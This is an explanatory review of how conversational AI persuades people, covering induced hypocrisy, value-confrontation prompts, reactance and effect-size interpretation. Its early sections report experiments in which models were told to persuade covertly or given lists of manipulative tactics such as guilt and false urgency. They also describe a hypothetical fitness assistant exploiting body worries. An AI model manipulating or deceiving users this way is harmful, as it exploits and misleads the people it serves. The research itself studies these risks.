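# How conversational AI uses social-psychological persuasion to change behaviour, and where the ethical limits lie

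## What persuasion by a conversational agent is, and how its effects are measured

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives. People use these agents to ask questions and draft letters, but a dialogue can also change whether someone exercises, signs a petition, gives money or closes an app. The persuasion techniques come mostly from social psychology and are decades older than the software. This influence is sometimes welcome, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that people seek out persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. The ethical difficulty is that the same software can serve the user or whoever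 deployed it, and the user often cannot tell which.

### From informing to coercing

Suppose a woman tells a fitness app one evening that she is tired and will skip tomorrow's run. The app replies that the rain should stop by seven in the morning and that regular running is good for her heart, then asks whether twenty minutes would be manageable. She writes back that she might do ten. Small changes to the app's reply would produce quite different kinds of influence.

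Giving her only the forecast is informing, because it supplies a fact without pushing her towards a choice. The line about her heart is persuasion in the narrow sense, which means influencing someone by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Simon (2026) uses the word this way in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. If the app set her alarm for half past six and let her cancel it with one tap, that would be a nudge, a change in how a choice is arranged that predictably shifts behaviour while keeping every option open and costs about the same. *What Is a Nudge?* adds that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, and gives the example of putting fruit at eye level.

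Manipulation bypasses, exploits or misleads a person's judgement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical fitness assistant that plays on users' worries about their bodies, with a pop-up about staying "date ready", and leaves out the risks of too much exercise because its training rewarded it for holding their attention. Deception leads somebody to a false belief, for instance that one missed run undoes a month of training. Language models also produce false statements that nobody intended, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot can intend anything in the ordinary sense, but the runner is misled either way. Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat, such as an app threatening to report a user's missed sessions to her employer.

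Writers disagree about how persuasion relates to manipulation. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes a standard scheme in bioethics in which manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues instead treat persuasion as the umbrella term, with manipulation as one branch and deception as a special case of manipulation. So an experimenter who reports a "persuasion effect" may well be counting both honest argument and manipulation. Real conversations also mix the two. As El-Sayed and colleagues note, a fitness coach can cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

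### How instructions steer a model

The operator of a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not see. To make the chatbot persuasive, the operator includes a goal and a strategy in this prompt. At every turn, the model receives the prompt and the conversation so far, and generates a reply that fits both. The instructions stay the same throughout, but the replies adapt to what the user writes, so if a runner writes that her knee hurts, the next message addresses the knee.

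In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) opened their prompts with the same instruction, which was to get the participant to sign a particular petition without revealing that the model was trying to persuade them. In the second of their two studies, they added a passage describing either one of several strategies or all of them, in which case the model could choose among them as the conversation went on.

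A few lines of instruction can substantially change how a model converses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a prompt that asked for facts and evidence led one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal. When the model was also given a list of manipulative tactics to use, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, 30.3% of its replies on public policy topics contained at least one. When it was given only the covert goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% did. Another language model counted the tactics, so these rates are estimates, but they suggest that a goal alone can lead a model to use some manipulative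 wording.

Prompting takes less effort, but developers can also train for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies per turn and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point opinion scale.

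A leaflet cannot respond to its reader, and a scripted chatbot can only follow branches written in advance. El-Sayed and colleagues list three differences with generative dialogue: the system can adjust to each answer in real time, it can work in small, hardly noticeable steps over a long relationship, and no human reviews most of what it writes. The 2025 experiments measured part of the difference. Conversation moved political opinions 41% more than a 200-word written message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more with the later GPT-4.5. Using background data about the person added less than one point under every method of personalisation the researchers tried. Responding to what somebody has just written is separate from tailoring a message to their profile, and its effect has not been directly tested in this way.

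Conversation is not always more persuasive than static text, though. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with a set of one-sided information cards, similar to a leaflet. The chatbot did better on most measures of finance and policy choices. On health supplements, the chatbot version given a goal but no listed tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed. The cards in that experiment were written as reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing.

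### Dissonance, reactance and the common techniques

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) gives the example of someone who strongly dislikes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. The person's discomfort depends on the balance between thoughts that conflict with eating the meat and thoughts that support it, such as wanting a pleasant evening, and more important thoughts count for more.

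Festinger described three ways to reduce the discomfort. The diner can change one side of the conflict, by giving up pork or by softening their view of the industry. They can add thoughts that make the conflict seem smaller, such as that this farm treats its pigs well. Or they can decide that one dinner hardly matters. An animal welfare campaigner wants the diner to give up pork, but a chatbot that provokes the discomfort does not control which of these the diner does. Induced hypocrisy, in which a person endorses a standard and then recalls failing to meet it, is meant to steer people towards changing their behaviour.

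The evidence for dissonance is less secure than its fame suggests. In the best-known type of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will shift more if they felt free to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports a repeat of this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, in which feeling free to refuse made no significant difference. Writing against one's own opinion did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, but composing the arguments might do that without any discomfort. The result counts against this one design and does not settle how well induced hypocrisy holds up.

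Reactance, which works against the persuader, is described in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* as the motivational state of a person who senses a threat to their freedom and wants to restore it. The attempt to persuade can itself be the threat. Reminding the runner that she promised herself three runs a week could produce useful discomfort, or it could sound like a telling-off. Reactance also gives an operator a motive to hide persuasion, since people who don't notice it have less to resist. Researchers measure reactance with simple questionnaires. The trial in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* asked people whether the message "tried to pressure me", and then about their anger and unfavourable thoughts.

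Several narrower techniques recur in the experiments. Commitment escalation, or foot-in-the-door, involves getting agreement to a small request so that a larger one seems like the consistent next step. Identity labelling involves describing someone as a certain sort of person, such as one who acts on their values, so that the requested act seems in character. Social proof relies on people's tendency to treat what others do or think as a guide to what they should do. Anticipated regret involves asking people to imagine how they will feel later if they do nothing. Implementation intentions are if-then plans that specify when, where and how to act, such as "if it is seven o'clock and dry, then I put my running shoes on".

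We can't tell from a technique's name whether a given use of it is fair. An if-then plan mostly helps people do what they already want to. Truthfully telling the runner that most of her club trains in the rain could simply inform her, even though Akbulut and colleagues classify pressure to conform as a manipulative tactic.

### What counts as a change

An attitude is how favourably a person views something, and an intention is what they plan to do. Self-reported behaviour is what they say they did, while observed behaviour is what another person or a device recorded them doing. A runner may like running, plan to go on Tuesday and tell an app on Wednesday that she went, while her watch shows that she stayed at home.

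In practice, these measures do not reliably predict one another. In the chatbot donation experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people's self-reported past donations did not significantly predict what they gave to the chatbot's charity, and their general attitude to giving was a weak predictor. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared fifteen combinations of model and prompt and found practically no relation between how far each one moved attitudes and how many extra signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05). With only fifteen cases, they could have missed a modest relation, but a second study with eight strategies found no significant relation either.

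The strictness of the measure also matters. Those experiments counted a signature only if the participant went to a real petition site, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities in their policy experiment and asked participants whether they were interested in signing. Participants believed the choice was real, so their answers are better evidence than an attitude, but weaker evidence than a completed signature.

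### How to read an effect size

Researchers can measure a petition chatbot's effect by randomly assigning people to different conversations, so that the groups differ only by chance at the outset. They would learn little from comparing people who chose to talk to the chatbot with people who did not, because those who chose to talk might already have sympathised with the cause.

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that tries to get them to sign a petition, and a control group of 1,000 talks to the same software about recycling. In the first group 320 people sign (32%), compared with 200 in the control group (20%). The effect is 12 percentage points, or 120 extra signatures, roughly one for every eight persuasive conversations. A press release could call the same result a 60% increase, since 32 is 60% more than 20. Some studies would instead report an odds ratio of about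 1.9, because the odds of signing are 320 to 680 in the first group and 200 to 800 in the control group.

Effects on attitudes require another unit, because a point on a seven-point scale is not the same size as a point on a 100-point scale. Researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the chatbot group ends up 0.3 points above the control group, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. The 2025 experiments found shifts of about 10 points on a 0–100 opinion scale, but these are averages across participants and do not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

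Every estimate is also somewhat uncertain because of chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI had an advantage of 5.9 points over professional canvassers, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 7.5. Roughly, values inside that range fit the data well. If the interval included zero, it would be unclear whether AI had any advantage.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Comparing a persuasive chat with a neutral one about recycling shows what the persuasive content adds to an ordinary conversation with an AI. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided information cards as their control, so their figures show what the chatbot added to one-sided reading. A small effect in that comparison is compatible with a large total influence.

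When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after their 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained. Nearly all of these numbers come from people who were paid for their attention, at about £12 an hour in the petition experiments. Simon thinks that getting people's attention outside such a study is the harder part.

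## Induced hypocrisy: how the method works and how well

Most people who waste water are in favour of saving it, so they will find little in an argument for saving water that they don't already accept. What people favour and what they do can differ widely. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) cites a 1972 study in which 94% of 500 people spoke favourably of removing litter, but only 2% picked up the litter that the experimenter had left in their way.

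Induced hypocrisy is a technique for people who support a cause but don't act on it. The social psychologist Elliot Aronson and colleagues developed it around 1990 from older dissonance experiments, in which people argue against their own opinion. Those experiments need participants who disagree with the cause, and few people oppose causes such as saving water. In induced hypocrisy, people argue for something they already believe, then feel discomfort when they remember that they don't live up to it.

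### The two steps

The person first speaks up for a standard, preferably in public, for example by signing a poster or recording a video for strangers. They then recall particular occasions when they fell short of it. *Being together in a situation of induced hypocrisy* (Fointiat, 2008) describes the resulting conflict as between "what I am preaching" and "what I have done", which people reduce by starting to do what they preached.

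According to the theory, both steps are needed because either one alone causes little discomfort. A man who only remembers a long shower can tell himself that he never claimed to be careful with water. If he only signs a poster, he may feel pleased with himself. Once he has done both, he can't undo the shower and would find it awkward to take back the signature, so the easiest thing to change is his next shower.

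In *The Hypocrisy Trap*, Hallsworth (2025) recommends making the endorsement as public as possible but keeping the recall of lapses private, because people who lose face tend to defend themselves. Jeff Stone, who helped create the method, similarly called a private reminder the key in Medical Xpress (2008). Hallsworth adds that the lapse should be recent, so that people can't say they were a different person then, and should involve the same act they have just recommended to others.

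### The condom and shower experiments

Aronson, Fried and Stone ran the founding experiment in 1991, on condom use. Every participant wrote a speech in favour of using condoms every time. Half then only rehearsed its arguments, while the others delivered it on video, believing that high school students would watch it as part of an AIDS prevention programme. The researchers also reminded half of each group of times when they had not used a condom. Participants who had both made the video and been reminded of their lapses expressed a significantly stronger intention than the other three groups to use condoms more than they had in the past.

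People can state an intention without acting on it, so Stone and colleagues repeated the design in a 1994 study with a purchase as the outcome. At the end, participants could buy condoms at a steep discount. In the group that had gone through both steps, 83% did so, a significantly larger share than in any of the other three groups. Buying condoms doesn't prove that people use them, however, and as Dickerson and colleagues remark, researchers can't observe that directly.

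During a drought, an experimenter at the University of California at Santa Cruz posed as a member of the campus water office and stopped 80 women on their way from the pool to the showers. All of them said they were in favour of saving water. One group answered a short survey meant to remind them that they sometimes wasted it, with questions such as whether they always turned the water off while soaping. Another group printed their names on a flyer that urged people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did the survey and then the flyer, and a fourth did neither. A second experimenter, who did not know which treatment each woman had received, timed their showers with a waterproof stopwatch while showering in the same communal room.

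| Group (20 women each) | Average shower, in seconds | Turned the water off while washing |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and flyer (hypocrisy) | 220.5 | 14 |
| Survey only | 248.3 | 14 |
| Flyer only | 241.1 | 14 |
| Neither | 301.8 | 7 |

The women in the hypocrisy group showered for 81 seconds (27%) less than the untreated group. A large sign in the shower room already told everyone, including the untreated group, to take shorter showers.

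This experiment is popular in textbooks, but its statistical evidence is weaker than the usual account suggests. The theory predicts that the two steps together have an effect that neither has alone, but the interaction between survey and flyer, which tests this, was not significant. Only the planned comparison between the hypocrisy group and the untreated group was significant. The hypocrisy group's showers were not significantly shorter than those of the women who did just one of the steps, and all three treated groups turned the water off equally often. With 20 women per group and widely varying shower lengths, the 95% confidence interval for the 81-second difference runs from almost zero to about 160 seconds. Even if the true effect were 81 seconds, a replication of the same size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

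Later descriptions of the method put the endorsement first and the recall second, but the swimmers did the survey before they signed the flyer, and the students in 1991 recalled their lapses between writing the speech and filming it. Perhaps the order matters less than having both the endorsement and the lapses in mind at once.

### Why it might work

According to Aronson, the method works because hypocrisy threatens a person's self-image. Most people think of themselves as honest, and preaching what they don't practise is evidence that they aren't. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this makes the change more durable than one produced by an argument, which a better argument can reverse, whereas people who have persuaded themselves have a personal stake in the change.

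The procedure may instead work by priming, which means reminding people of the standard just before they have a chance to act on it. Dickerson and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the flyer contained nothing that wasn't already in the survey or on the sign on the wall, but they conceded that they could not rule it out. The data on turning the water off look rather like priming, because either the survey or the flyer alone doubled the number of women who did it, and using both had no further effect.

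Other researchers emphasise what people think society expects of them. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, which covers five studies with 774 participants, reports a larger hypocrisy effect among people who believed more strongly that there was a social norm to follow. In two of the studies, participants' sense that they had strayed from the norm statistically accounted for part of the change in behaviour. This is decent evidence that norms matter, but weaker evidence against the self-image account, because a person who breaks a norm they take seriously will probably think worse of themselves too.

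Guilt could be what makes the method work under either account. Hallsworth writes that the method works when people feel guilt and backfires when they feel shame. People feel guilt about something they did and can put right, and shame about the sort of person they are. This distinction fits the advice about private reminders, but the usual questionnaires are poorly suited to testing it. One common scale averages people's ratings of how uncomfortable, embarrassed, bothered and anxious they feel, so the score doesn't separate embarrassment from the other feelings.

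These explanations have different consequences for designing a conversation. If priming causes the behaviour change, a friendly reminder at the right moment would be enough, and there would be no reason to make anybody uncomfortable. If norms cause it, the designer should establish what other people in the same position think is right before asking about lapses. If the self-image explanation is correct, reassuring the person that they are basically good could remove the pressure to change their behaviour.

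### How people get out of it

Changing one's behaviour takes more effort than the other ways to relieve dissonance. People can instead excuse the lapse or play it down. They can also restore their good opinion of themselves by thinking of another good thing they do, such as giving blood, without shortening their showers.

In *Consistent or inconsistent?*, Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022) tried to observe this behaviour in an online study of 222 people. All participants read a text about carbon emissions and each individual's responsibility for them. One group then rated how often in the past month they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things, another rated how often they had done them, and a control group only read the text.

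Recalling failures made people feel worse. Their negative emotions averaged 2.66 on a five-point scale, against 1.93 in the control group. But their intentions to behave better were the same as the control group's, at 5.39 out of 7. Instead, agreement that changing their lifestyle was unnecessary rose from 1.94 to 2.62. They were also more likely than people who had recalled successes to say that they didn't know how to change, but did not differ significantly from the control group on this excuse. So people responded to the discomfort, at least in part, by justifying their behaviour.

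The people who recalled their successes had a different excuse, agreeing more than either of the other groups that they had already done enough. An agent that praises a user's past efforts before asking for more could prompt the same excuse, although this group's intentions were only slightly lower and the difference was not statistically significant.

Sometimes the method makes behaviour worse. Hallsworth describes a field experiment with shoppers in Paris. Some signed a poster against plastic bags, while others signed it and then recalled times they had used the bags. The second group took more plastic bags at the checkout. Reactance or habit could explain this. Blunter appeals can also backfire. In an earlier shower study that Dickerson and colleagues mention, signs asking for short showers annoyed some people so much that they sabotaged the signs and took extremely long showers.

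### What the pooled studies found

Single experiments have produced mixed results, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is a better guide. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure increased both intentions and behaviour compared with control groups.

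For intentions, the average effect was a correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.46). It was based on 19 results from 1,127 people, according to Bosone and colleagues, who used the figure to plan their own study. For two groups of equal size, this correlation corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for an exercise that takes a few minutes. But the results average only about 59 people each. Small studies tend to get published when they happen to find a big effect, so an average of such studies will be too high. Including the nine unpublished studies reduces this bias but probably does not remove it.

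Priolo and colleagues could not establish whether the procedure causes psychological discomfort, because too few studies had measured it in three decades of research. This matters because the dissonance account explains the procedure's effect entirely by that discomfort. Bosone and colleagues have since shown that recalling failures can make people uncomfortable, but their participants' intentions did not change.

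The meta-analysis also raised doubts about the first step. Recalling lapses could increase both intentions and behaviour by itself, without any endorsement beforehand. If so, the speeches and posters would be superfluous, and the method would shrink to asking people when they last fell short. (Prompts that simply ask people to compare their conduct with their values are the subject of the next section.)

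Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, compared 16 studies whose first step made the standard strongly salient with 19 whose first step did so weakly. In the first set, the full procedure had a moderate effect compared with both control groups and groups that only recalled lapses. In the second set, its effect was weak or not significant. This probably means that endorsing the standard does matter and that many experimenters rushed it. A weak first step might also explain the null result of Bosone and colleagues, whose participants read about a standard but never had to advocate it. However, the studies with a strong first step may have differed in other ways, such as the behaviour they tried to change.

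*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports a null result for essays against one's own opinion, which also bears on the theory. The result held when the researchers varied which data they excluded and allowed for differences between laboratories. Much of the credibility of induced hypocrisy came from the older essay experiments, so the evidence for it must now come more from its own studies, which are far smaller.

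How long any change lasts is uncertain. Hallsworth describes an experiment in Vietnam in which children watched a video about sugar, recorded a summary of it for pupils at other schools and then picked a milk drink. They chose sweetened milk less often than children who had seen a video about transport, but the effect was weaker if they spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire before choosing. As Hallsworth tells it, the children advocated a standard without recalling any lapses, so the result mostly concerns the method's first step, advocacy. Stone told Hallsworth that the method may be most useful for opening a "teachable moment", which other techniques have to exploit.

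Some figures are more encouraging. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which a public commitment reduced household energy use for six months or more, again without asking people to recall their lapses. In *A Systematic Review of Cognitive Dissonance-Based Interventions for Health Behavior*, Hagerman and Choo-Kang (2026) found benefits at a follow-up in 16 of 21 studies, most of which used induced hypocrisy, induced compliance or both. Most also relied on self-reported behaviour, which is a particular weakness here because people who have just been made to feel like hypocrites have an extra reason to report improvement.

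### A water-saving conversation

None of these experiments needed a computer, but the same steps are easy to carry out in a chat. Suppose a water company offers its customers an AI assistant during a dry summer, and a customer called Maya opens it. In its first message, the assistant tells her that it is an AI system run by the company, that it will try to get her to use less water, and that it will ask about her own habits, which some people find uncomfortable. She can end the conversation whenever she likes.

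It then asks whether she thinks people in the area should be saving water now. Maya writes that of course they should, because the reservoir is half empty. It asks if she would put that into a sentence or two for the company's online noticeboard, where her neighbours can read it under her first name. She types, "It's everyone's reservoir. Two minutes less in the shower won't hurt you."

This is the endorsement, made in her own words to a real audience. On the self-image account, she therefore has a public statement to live up to. On the norm account, the noticeboard should also influence her, because she can see there that her neighbours expect the same of one another.

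The assistant tells Maya that her next answer will not go on the noticeboard, then asks, "Thinking about the past week, was there a shower that ran longer than it needed to?" Maya admits that yesterday she stood under the water for a quarter of an hour thinking about work. If the theory is right, she should start to feel discomfort at this point without any help. A reply such as "So you don't do what you tell your neighbours to do" would make the contradiction plainer, but it would also risk shame and reactance. The assistant instead writes that plenty of people have showers like that, and asks how she feels about hers in light of what she wrote for the noticeboard.

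"The golf course uses more water in a night than I do in a year," Maya answers. She is excusing her own shower by making it look trivial. She could also have said that she doesn't own a car, or told the assistant to mind its own business, in which case it should stop. The assistant replies that it has no figures for the golf course and that she may well be right. It asks if there is still anything she would like to do differently herself. Maya writes that she could turn the water off while she washes her hair. The assistant asks when she will next wash it, and she says tomorrow, after her run.

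That last question turns a vague resolution into an if-then plan, which is not part of induced hypocrisy. If Maya's water use fell, the company could not tell whether the plan or the discomfort was responsible. The question is still worth including because not knowing what to do is one of the excuses people use. The later section on manipulation covers whether a company may fairly provoke this discomfort, even openly.

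### Tests by chatbots, robots and language models

Searches of the web and preprint servers found no experiment in which a chatbot, robot or language model took people through both steps. The searches did not cover the medical database PubMed, so a trial may exist there. For now, the claim that an AI agent can change behaviour through induced hypocrisy is an inference from studies that used human experimenters, paper questionnaires and web pages.

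The web-based programmes come closest in format to conversational AI. The University of Newcastle's *Driving down phone use behind the wheel* (2026) describes an online programme tested with 175 Australian drivers aged 18 to 25, who reported using their phones less for at least a month. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology were partners in that study, and the university's description of a web-based programme for drivers of the same age, *An innovative web-based education initiative to reduce young drivers' smartphone use*, names induced hypocrisy as the method. Hallsworth also cites an Australian study of young drivers in which an online version did better than a face-to-face one, and suggests that people find it easier to change when nobody is sitting opposite and judging them. These results show that the method can work without a human in the room, but a fixed web page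 cannot respond to what a driver writes, so they don't show what a conversation would add.

Researchers have also tried using language models to reduce water use in showers, the behaviour targeted in the Santa Cruz experiment, but without inducing hypocrisy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, ran a five-week trial with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. A chatbot sent all of them a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group also received personalised suggestions written by a language model, each set in an everyday situation and with an estimate of the savings. This group's saving rate for electricity was 18.3 percentage points higher than that of students who got a plain text report. For hot water in the shower it was 9.8 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087,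 above the usual threshold of 0.05).

Those students saw how much they used and how they compared with similar students, but they never advocated a standard or described a lapse, so the trial is evidence for practical suggestions rather than for induced hypocrisy. It is still relevant to induced hypocrisy because all the groups learned about their own consumption, and the extra savings came from telling people what to do about it. A conversation that only exposed the gap between a person's standards and behaviour would leave out the practical suggestions that helped in Beijing.

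*A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (2014) reports experiments in which a robot commented on people's energy use, and negative comments had the strongest effect. The criticism came from the robot, though, and induced hypocrisy is supposed to work because people criticise themselves.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including identity labelling, anticipated regret and commitment escalation, but not induced hypocrisy. One exploratory finding was that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is encouraging for induced hypocrisy, because Aronson and colleagues designed the method for such people.

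Some of what the method needs may be harder for software to provide. The first step depends on an audience, and it isn't clear that stating one's principles to a chatbot commits anybody to them, which is why Maya's message went to her neighbours. The second step depends on privacy. A chatbot shows no visible disapproval, so people may confess to it more readily than to a person, but the company can store what they confess, and users who think of that may feel watched. A model can also answer each excuse as it comes up, which a flyer can't do. This might keep people from explaining away their discomfort, or it might make them feel cornered and react as the shoppers in Paris did.

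A direct test would not be hard to design. A water company could randomly assign customers to a chat with both steps, only the endorsement, only the recall, or a neutral topic, and then read their meters for a few months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 400 households in each, many more than the 20 people per group at Santa Cruz.

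## Asking people to compare their values with their conduct

A value-behaviour consistency prompt is a message that asks a person to compare their conduct with a value they hold. It asks less of people than induced hypocrisy, because they do not have to recommend the value to others first. A chatbot could say, "You said the environment matters to you. How does that fit with what you had for dinner?" Research on such comparisons began with pencil and paper around 1970, and early experimenters reported effects that lasted more than a year. Newer tests of brief prompts and chatbots have mostly found much weaker effects.

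### Rokeach's value rankings

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach treated a person's values as a ranked list. Nearly everyone approves of both freedom and equality, so researchers learn more by making people rank them. In experiments at Michigan State University that Rokeach reported in 1971, students ranked 18 values by importance. They then saw the average ranking from other students at the university, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter told them this suggested that students cared far more about their own freedom than about other people's.

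Next, the students gave their view of civil rights demonstrations. A second table showed that people who sympathised with the demonstrators ranked equality higher than people who did not. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights wanted freedom for themselves but were indifferent to everyone else's. The students compared both tables with their own answers and rated how satisfied they were with their rankings. A control group ranked the values but saw no tables.

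Rokeach called this value self-confrontation. The conflict was within a student's own rankings, or between a ranking and a political attitude, not yet between values and conduct. Rokeach thought that students who saw themselves as fair-minded would dislike finding equality near the bottom of their list, so they would move it up and in time act accordingly.

Three to five months later, the students received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, that invited them to join for a dollar and did not mention the experiment. Most students in both groups ignored it, but more than twice as many from the self-confrontation group as from the control group responded favourably. The self-confrontation group still ranked equality higher 15 to 17 months after the session, and the students who had been most dissatisfied with their rankings during the session tended to change the most.

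Joining an organisation by post, months after a session of less than an hour, demands more of people than the behavioural outcomes used in most chatbot studies. It is less clear that the students joined because they were confronted with their own answers. They also heard which answers the experimenter disapproved of, and in 1972 Rokeach and his colleague McLellan found similar long-term changes among students who had seen only other people's rankings. Simple conformity can't explain those changes, since the average student ranked equality low. Those students may have silently compared the rankings with their own, or a short lecture on other people's selfishness may have been enough.

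In a study published in 1988, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban tested the method on weight loss, which is easier to measure. They reported that people who succeeded in losing weight tended to value wisdom more than happiness, while people who failed did the reverse. They told a group of overweight adults about this pattern and had them compare it with their own value rankings. Over two months, these participants lost more weight than people in a discussion group or an untreated group, and they kept the advantage for another year. But the experiment had only 87 participants, and presumably most already wanted to lose weight.

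Rokeach also tried the method on a mass audience, with the sociologist Sandra Ball-Rokeach and the psychologist Joel Grube. One evening in 1979, all three network television stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State showed the same half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*. Its presenters described how Americans ranked freedom, equality and "a world of beauty", and invited viewers to consider whether they agreed. Stations in Yakima, a nearby city that served as the control, did not show it. Over the following months, people in both places received letters asking them to donate to causes connected with racial equality, women's equality and the environment.

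In their 1984 book on the project, Ball-Rokeach and colleagues reported that people who watched the programme without interruption gave more than people who did not watch. Viewers had chosen to watch, so they may have been more generous to begin with. Viewers who were interrupted by a phone call or a child also gave less than uninterrupted viewers, which is a better comparison because both groups had chosen to watch. Even so, people with busy households may have less money or time for appeals, and a single pair of cities can differ in many ways.

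Neither the students nor the television viewers knew that researchers were counting their replies to these letters. That makes the results more believable, since nobody was trying to please an experimenter. It also means that the researchers tested people's conduct without their consent.

### A prompt about eating meat

Graça and co-authors (2026), writing in *Appetite*, applied the comparison to meat eating. They recruited 1,070 meat-eaters who were demographically representative of the UK. A reflection prompt encouraged participants to consider how their meat eating might conflict with concern for the environment, and an action plan prompt offered practical suggestions for eating less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive one prompt, both or neither. They expected both prompts to increase willingness to cut down, particularly in combination.

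The reflection prompt had no significant effect on people's willingness to eat less meat, and the action plan lowered it, according to Faunalytics' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!*, a summary written for animal advocates. Both prompts made people feel pressured, and the two together did so most. Participants who felt more pressured were also less willing to cut down on meat, which fits the theory of reactance. But this last finding is a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of eating less meat will probably find any message about it pushy.

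A prompt could have an average effect near zero because it persuades some people and annoys others. Graça and co-authors found differences of this sort. People with stronger antisocial tendencies, such as low empathy and little concern for whether their actions are moral, were already less willing to cut down, and the intervention made them even less willing. This doesn't show that everyone else became more willing, and the study measured only what people said immediately afterwards.

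The practical suggestions did worst, which is odd because similar suggestions helped the students in the Beijing dormitory trial save electricity. This is possibly because the students could switch things off without giving up much they enjoyed, whereas the meat-eaters were advised to give up a food they liked and had not said they wanted to stop eating. The Beijing trial also measured consumption, while the British study asked about willingness, and people who resent a suggestion when they fill in a questionnaire could still follow it a week later.

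Other research on meat doesn't suggest that raising the subject always backfires. The first of three studies in *Meating Conflict* confirmed that people who feel more conflicted about meat eat less of it, and the other two provided evidence that this conflict motivates them to avoid it. *Why so defensive?* found no boomerang effect on men who saw material promoting plant-based diets, even though their negative feelings partly explained their defensiveness. But *Immediate backfire?*, an experiment with 611 people in the UK, found that a nudge could backfire after people had pledged to choose sustainable food, because of its effect on their short-term intentions.

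Few of these studies test the effect of comparing values with conduct on its own. *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?*, a 2025 review, counted 21 North American and six European studies that addressed cognitive dissonance about meat. Most tried to provoke it by reminding people that meat comes from animals, for example with a picture of the animal next to the dish. Such a picture may work by causing disgust or pity, without people comparing their conduct with their values.

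### Chatbots that talk about the environment

A conversation should work better than a fixed prompt, because a chatbot can find out what someone cares about before mentioning what they do. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have run the largest experiments on this with environmental chatbots. Their results also depended heavily on whether a person or an AI was answering.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, recruited 1,200 American adults and analysed data from 1,129. Each participant either read a fixed text or had a five-round chat about climate change and plastic. One version of the chatbot first asked about age, hobbies and location, then about the person's stance on climate change and what stopped them from living more sustainably, while the other asked no personal questions. The text or chat used one of four strategies: appealing to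 moral values, connecting people with their future selves, recommending specific actions, or letting the model choose its own approach.

The participants' views barely changed. Their prior beliefs predicted almost everything they said afterwards, and the moral appeal made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. There were two small exceptions. The future-self strategy slightly raised intentions when the personalised chatbot used it (p = 0.04), and the chatbot that asked no personal questions slightly raised scores on a scale of green consumer values (p = 0.034). With so many outcomes and conditions, two such results could easily arise by chance.

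The fixed text was persuasive too, so the comparison between groups shows only what a chat adds to the text. However, people's answers changed very little between the before and after questionnaires, so the text itself is unlikely to have had a large effect.

Doudkin and colleagues repeated the procedure with language models playing the participants. They based some simulated people on the real participants' profiles and invented the others. In one comparison, intentions to behave sustainably, converted to a 0–100 scale, rose by less than one point among the humans, about 11 among the simulated people based on real profiles and about 19 among the invented ones.

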